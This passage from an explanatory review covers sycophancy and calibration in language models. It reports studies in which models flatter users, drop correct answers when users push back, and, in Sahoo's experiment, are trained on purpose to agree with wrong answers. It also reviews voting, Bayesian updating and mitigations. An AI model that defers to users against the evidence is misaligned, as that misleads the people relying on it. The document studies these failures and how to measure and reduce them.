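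Their repair suggests that a model can keep what it learns from preference tuning without being overconfident. After the extra fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' replies to the originals' between 47% and 62% of the time, so the models had kept most of their quality as assistants. The optimisation method may also affect calibration. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) kept the reward model but replaced reinforcement learning with repeated fine-tuning on the highest-scoring replies, and reports better calibration than with standard RLHF.

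SFT alone can cause much of the loss of calibration in a model's probabilities, and preference tuning can add to that loss and also inflate the model's stated confidence. How much each contributes depends on the training recipe. Xiao and colleagues chose Tülu 3 over Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same base model, because Meta's version was already fairly well calibrated.

### Confidence when a user takes a side

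Researchers have to measure confidence while a user is expressing a view to connect calibration with flattery. *Check My Work?* (2025) did this with simulated students who mention an answer when they ask a question. In one example, the model gave the correct option a 64% probability when the student mentioned no answer, and it shifted probability toward the wrong options when the student named them. Most models changed their answers on as many as 10–20% of questions. Correct suggestions nearly always improved accuracy, and wrong ones usually lowered it.

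A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence moves with the user's suggestions. In the invented sugar example, the untuned model gives B a probability of 0.50 after the user suggests it. That is too high if people who make such suggestions are correct 20% of the time, but about right if they are correct half the time. Tests in which the user is always wrong can't distinguish a model that flatters users from one that gives their suggestions reasonable weight.

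*BASIL* (2025) addresses part of this problem. The model estimates the probability of an outcome three times: from the evidence alone, after learning that an unnamed person predicts the outcome, and after the user predicts it in the first person. An unnamed stranger's prediction and an unnamed user's prediction provide about the same evidence, so a larger shift toward the user's prediction is hard to justify. The stranger isn't a perfect control, though. The researchers expected that mentioning only the stranger's opinion would hint that the user leaned the same way.

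In the most direct experiment, Sahoo trained a model to flatter and measured its calibration. The model, Qwen3 8B, earned a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and earned a bonus for confident language. After 750 training steps, its expected calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). A control model that Sahoo fine-tuned on correct trivia answers scored 0.099.

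Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. The training may have been too weak, since Sahoo reports that the model resisted it and, before training, had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. The model may also have learned to flatter but had no opportunity to do so on the MMLU questions, which contained no user opinion. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that flattery causes the large calibration losses seen in released models.

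Two models in Xiao and colleagues' table allow another rough check. Preference tuning made Tülu 3 8B less likely to abandon correct answers and OLMo 2 7B more likely to do so. After DPO, Tülu 3 was the worse calibrated of the two, with an ECE of 0.195 compared with 0.156 for OLMo 2, which is the opposite of what we would expect if lost calibration were a sign of flattery. This is a weak test because it covers only two models and has no ECE from before DPO.

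### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a bias that seems to work against flattery. They asked six models how likely a given answer to a question was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the answer when it was supposedly their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the models stated a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

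Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this "ownership bias" with sycophancy, which should have made the models more confident in the user's answer. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the user's message presented the answer as part of an exam question without saying that the user believed it, so there was no opinion to flatter. The researchers also tried all four options in turn, so most of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen.

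A model with this bias can still give in to users. Sharma and colleagues saw assistants drop correct answers after stating high confidence in them, so high stated confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer when the user objects. Confidence can also drift during a conversation even when the user takes no side. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies changes caused by the model's own earlier replies, and uses neutral requests for more detail to keep sycophancy out of the measurement.

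Ownership bias can be used to improve calibration without retraining. Moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating brought calibration much closer to the base models' level. The models were still overconfident. Their ratings for the four options should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers asked. When the answers were presented as the models' own, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%.

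### Reasoning models

Most of these measurements require an immediate answer, while many newer models reason at length first. Reasoning can disturb calibration even without any tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's replies share the same meaning and compared that with how often they are right. Base models were well calibrated on maths problems when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first. For instance, a model might reach the same answer in 60% of its attempts, while answers that common are right 80% of the time.

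Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. A model usually can't do this before working through the problem. Overconfidence after post-training and underconfidence after reasoning could therefore partly cancel out, in which case a reasoning model's ECE would be a poor measure of either.

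Developers publish few figures that could settle the question. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any.

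## When a majority answer is more reliable than one fitted to the user

Studies of sycophancy measure how much a model changes its answer to fit the user, but most can't show whether it should have changed. Fitting the answer to the user makes it worse if the user knows less than the many writers the model learned from, but can make it better if the user knows more or the question is about the user's own life.

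### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. Suppose n people vote on a question with two possible answers, where n is odd. Each has the same chance p of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

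Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time with 11 voters, and larger groups do worse. Voting therefore helps only when the voters are more often right than wrong.

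### Voting over one model's samples

A majority answer can come from a single model. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, a method in which a model reasons through the same question several times and the researcher keeps the most common final answer. With enough samples, this is the answer the model is most likely to give. If tuning has concentrated the model's probability on that answer, the model gives it nearly every time, so one sample provides much of the same benefit.

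Self-consistency works well in mathematics, probably because wrong attempts produce many different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right number in 40% of its attempts and each of six wrong numbers in 10%. With enough samples, the right number almost always gets the most votes. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right in 40% of its attempts would lose the vote, because all its errors give the same wrong answer.

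Repeated samples also differ from Condorcet's voters because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model is right in 90% of attempts on six questions and 15% on another four. Its average accuracy is 60%, the same as the voters' in the first example. But a majority vote over 11 samples almost always gets the first six questions right and the other four wrong, so accuracy stays at about 60%.

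In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 samples per question from each of five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. None of the five voting methods consistently beat a single sample, even when the researchers pooled all the models, and none did better than chance on the questions about future events.

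On the expert questions, taken from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This result exaggerates the problem, because the test's compilers deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also credit the success of voting in mathematics to programs that filter out wrong answers, but self-consistency works without one. A better explanation is that wrong answers are scattered, so they split the vote.

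### Errors that models share

Polling different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked whether they do, using 71 models' answers to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

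More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Training on similar text is another likely cause, but shared knowledge can't explain all of the agreement. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more often than chance.

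Averaging forecasts reduces error less when the forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Averaging would therefore reduce the variance by only 15% for the three models, compared with 53% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

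A majority can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Voting across models helps when their errors overlap less. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had one model write 12 candidate solutions to each problem, then used agreement among different models to choose one. This beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points, and the paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors.

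### Popular misconceptions

A vote is least useful when most voters share a false belief, which is likely on the questions in TruthfulQA. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced the test in 2021, the largest models were generally the least truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write.

In two cases, tuning moved a model's answers away from a popular consensus and toward the truth. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In 2023 it reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

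Users can often talk small tuned models out of correct answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered only 40–44% of the test questions correctly. When a user then suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 23–52% of their correct answers.

Repeating a popular mistake and agreeing with a user may be related inside a model. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023) describes an experiment that used examples of agreement with users' opinions to find a direction in a model's activations. Shifting the activations along that direction could raise or lower the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

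### When the user should change the answer

A user's message can contain evidence. If a parent pastes in a trial the model hadn't considered, the model should reconsider its answer about sugar. Ma and colleagues gave four models a reference note after a wrong answer, and the models corrected 54–64% of their wrong answers on average. When the user presented the same note as a personal belief, beginning "I think", the models gave the user too little weight and corrected only 40–56%.

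A message can also contain personal facts that change the correct answer. A parent who asks how much sugar a child can eat and mentions that the child has diabetes needs a different answer than most parents do, so the majority answer does not apply.

Different values can justify different advice even when the facts are the same. Two parents can both accept that sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity and still disagree about sweets at a party, because one cares more about teeth and the other about the child joining in. A model can fit its recommendation to each of them, but it should give both the same account of the evidence.

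A bare statement of belief, such as "I think the answer is B", is evidence only to the extent that people who say it tend to be right.

Counting agreement isn't enough to measure flattery, because some claims deserve agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates those claims from the ones that don't. In the hh-rlhf ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable reply to a valid factual claim 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For contested factual claims, the difference was 9.8 points. Some of the raters' apparent taste for agreement is thus a preference for correct replies. But in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' replies, the difference reached 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral and personal matters.

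### How far "I think it is B" should move a model

Bayes' rule gives the right size of change if we know how often such users are right. Suppose that users who name an answer to a four-option question are right with probability q, and that the wrong ones are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A user then says B with probability q if B is true, and with probability (1 − q)/3 if another option is true. Hearing "I think it is B" should multiply the odds of B by the ratio of these two probabilities:

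new odds of B = old odds of B × 3q/(1 − q)

If users do no better than guessing (q = 0.25), the factor is 1 and the model's probabilities shouldn't change. The table shows the rule applied to the untuned and sharpened models in the sugar example, which gave B probabilities of 0.25 and 0.03, respectively, before the user spoke.

| Such users are right | Factor | Untuned: B | Untuned: C | Sharpened: B | Sharpened: C |
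|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 7 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 27 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The untuned model should switch to B if such users are right more than about 44% of the time, and the sharpened model only if they are right more than about 91% of the time. This higher threshold is justified if the sharpened model's confidence of 0.95 in C is accurate. If the model is right on only 60% of such questions, it should start from 0.60 like the untuned model, and its overconfidence will make it keep C when it should switch to B.

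The same rule gives a rough check on Yao and colleagues' measurements. In base models, a user's stated opinion shifted the log-odds of an option by about one unit more than merely mentioning the option did. That shift would be appropriate if users were right 48% of the time on four-option questions. Three of the released models shifted by two to four units, which would be appropriate if users were right 71% to 95% of the time, though general sharpening may explain some of the larger shift.

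Little is known about how often real users are right, and the rate surely varies by subject. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined real health conversations in which people sought treatment recommendations. It reports that a high percentage of their leading questions, which suggest a treatment, were potentially misleading or inappropriate.

The assumption that wrong users spread evenly across the wrong answers fails for popular misconceptions. Most Americans believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, so many people would say B whether or not it was true. If 90% would say it when true and 75% when false, the factor is only 1.2, and the untuned model should raise the probability of B from 0.25 to about 0.29. The model has also already read this belief many times, so one more person repeating it adds very little evidence.

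### How models weigh users against other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models respond to the strength of evidence. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 exam questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a wrong option was right. Some prompts stated how often the claim's source had been right on earlier questions. The models adopted the source's answer more often when that figure was higher.

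Credible sources, such as experts and reference works, influenced the models much more than users did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. But an unsupported claim from the user had more effect than the same claim from a neutral third party, a difference that is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

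The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, but this made little difference to how much a user's false claim swayed them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore argue that factual sycophancy comes mostly from giving a claim too much weight, and that the wish for approval matters less than people assume. Preference tuning could still be a cause, because training on approval could create a habit of agreeing that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

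Models that adopted fewer suggestions from users also tended to adopt fewer from more credible sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% from the user and 98% from the source. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so neither model's behaviour was ideal. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only users.

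Training can have the same side effect. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, it gave in to users 33 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when given evidence. Training on both skills together removed most of this conflict in Llama 3.1, but not in all four models tested.

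Sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama 3.1 8B to zero, choosing those that most supported sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell and general ability hardly changed, but the model also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when they were right. A developer who measures only sycophancy could therefore mistake a model that is harder to correct for a better one.

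### Departures from rational updating

*BASIL*, by Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, tests whether a model's estimates fit together, which doesn't require an answer key. The model states how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then fixes what the model should believe after seeing the evidence:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

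Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It also estimates that a raised offer appears in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 20% of those that fail. After a raised offer, its estimate of the chance of a deal should rise to 75%. Its Bayesian error is the difference between 75% and the estimate it actually gives.

The researchers tested models on forecasts of how conversations would end and on judgements of morality and cultural acceptability. Every model moved further toward a prediction when it was attributed to the user than when it was attributed to a third person with a common first name. The extra shift in log-odds was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, which would move a model from 50% to 52% and 65%, respectively.

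This extra deference didn't always increase the error. When the user agreed with the direction in which a model had moved on the evidence, a model that had moved too far usually got worse, while one that had moved too little usually got closer to the right figure. In the negotiation example, a model that rose from 65% to 72% after hearing the user's opinion would have a smaller error for a bad reason. But *BASIL* calculates the correct figure from the evidence alone, so it gives the user's prediction no weight, even though a well-informed user's prediction would deserve some.

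Fine-tuning a small Llama model on its own most consistent estimates cut the extra effect of the user from 1.16 units to 0.12. However, its response to a third person's prediction rose from about zero to 0.66. This means that much of its deference to users had become deference to people in general.

SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) sorts changed answers by their outcome. Under pressure, models changed between right and wrong answers in about 58% of cases. In about 15% of cases, the change was regressive, from right to wrong. The rest were progressive, from wrong to right, as *PARROT* (2025) also notes in its survey of such tests. When models yielded, they therefore corrected about three times as many answers as they spoiled.

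SycEval's results don't show that yielding is usually wise. Its challenger disagrees with every answer, so it pushes the model toward the truth whenever the model starts out wrong, but real users have no answer key to tell them when that is. *FIGS* (2026) also objects that SycEval puts a model that responds to a valid correction in the same category as one that gives in without a reason.

Yang and colleagues count only regressive changes, since a progressive change isn't clearly an error. That avoids penalising good corrections but ignores those that were right only by luck. It would be fairer to judge whether the user's message justified the change at the time, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad recommend, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a groundless claim is sometimes true.

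### User profiles, memory and long conversations

Many assistants now receive a profile of the user or a record of earlier conversations along with each question. This context can include relevant personal facts, but it also gives the model evidence of what the user wants to hear.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the second effect in 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages from particular invented users, designed to invite agreement, and placed different material before each message. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, where the model agreed but should have corrected, qualified or resisted the user's claim, by 7 percentage points.

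In the same kind of test, long analytical text slightly lowered the rate, so long context alone wasn't the cause. But a conversation with a different invented person raised it, so the increase doesn't require information about this particular user's views. Perhaps any personal conversation makes a warm, agreeable reply seem more fitting.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Because the messages were designed to elicit agreement, the results don't show how often a profile improves an answer by supplying a useful fact. Developers would need to test both effects before deciding whether a profile makes answers more reliable overall. Placing a profile before every question is hard to defend when most factual questions have the same answer for everyone.

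### Turning a claim into a question

Removing the user's opinion from the prompt is a simple way to recover the neutral answer. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", and turned each into statements expressing different degrees of certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and two AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy.

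Replies to the questions scored close to zero, and replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Telling a model to rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Using a separate model for the rewriting worked even better, perhaps because the answering model was not given the original statement.

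Dubois and colleagues chose topics without clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting the user's message makes answers more accurate. By Bayes' rule, rewriting should improve accuracy when the user's opinion carries little information and reduce it when the user is an expert. A careful rewrite would remove only the opinion and keep any evidence or personal facts.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

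Rewriting protects an answer without changing the model. A developer without an answer key could train the model by rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own replies, but this would reward flattery if most of those replies flatter the user. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed for surveys in 2004, avoids this by rewarding answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

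Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, turned this into a training reward. A user states an opinion on a true-or-false question, and the model writes 64 replies. Each gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward is

ln(actual share of the answer / predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions. A reply's prediction score rises as its prediction gets closer to how the group answered.

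Suppose the user says "true", and every reply predicts that 75% of replies will agree, but only 60% do. The first part of the reward is then ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, for each "true" reply and ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, for each "false" reply. Training therefore favours "false", even though it is the minority answer. If every reply agreed with the user and predicted that all the others would too, every reply would get zero and training would have no effect.

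The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, honest answers earn more on average than answers that copy the user, if the group is large enough. An honest answer here is the one the model would give on its own, and it may still be false.

In SmolLM3 3B, this training reduced the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the user's opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Without the opinion, accuracy fell by two points, which could easily be chance on 100 test questions. The training therefore seems to have helped the model keep answers it already knew, without teaching it new facts.

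Results on other models were weaker. Phi-3 improved, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose its checkpoint by hand. Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 showed no significant reduction on these questions. Wei and colleagues' older method of fine-tuning on random user opinions did slightly better on SmolLM3, with a final rate of 1%, and used about one eightieth of the computation. However, that method needs correct answers to train on.

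The theory also doesn't fully explain why sycophancy fell. Rewarding only the predictions still reduced it by about 14 points, although that part of the reward doesn't depend on a reply's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt itself may have discouraged agreement by describing a reward for surprisingly common answers.

A related rule, which picks whichever answer is more common than the models predicted, has done badly at finding the truth. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used it to choose among finished answers on Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. The rule works only if some respondents know the truth and expect the others to miss it, which doesn't happen when the models share the same misconception.

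### Which answer to rely on

The table applies these results to common kinds of question. "Neutral answer" means the model's modal answer.

| Kind of question | More reliable answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or puzzle with many possible wrong answers | The majority of several attempts | Wrong attempts tend to scatter |
| Well-documented fact, and the user only states a belief | The neutral answer | The belief usually adds little evidence |
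| Popular misconception | The expert view, checked against a source | Users, base models and several models together may share the mistake |
| Specialist question that models often get wrong | A reliable document or the best-tested model | A vote can repeat a shared error |
| Forecast | An average of people who judge independently | Models' forecasting errors overlap too much |
| The user supplies good new evidence | The revised answer | The neutral answer didn't take it into account |
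| The user is an expert and the model is unsure | An answer that leans toward the user | The user's record justifies a larger change |
| Advice that depends on health, money or other circumstances | An answer fitted to the user's facts | The typical answer assumes a typical person |
| Choice that depends on taste or values | A recommendation fitted to the user, with the same facts for everyone | People can want different things without disagreeing about the facts |
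| Quarrel that the user describes | A provisional answer that considers the other side | The user gives one account, and a forum's majority reflects its own customs |
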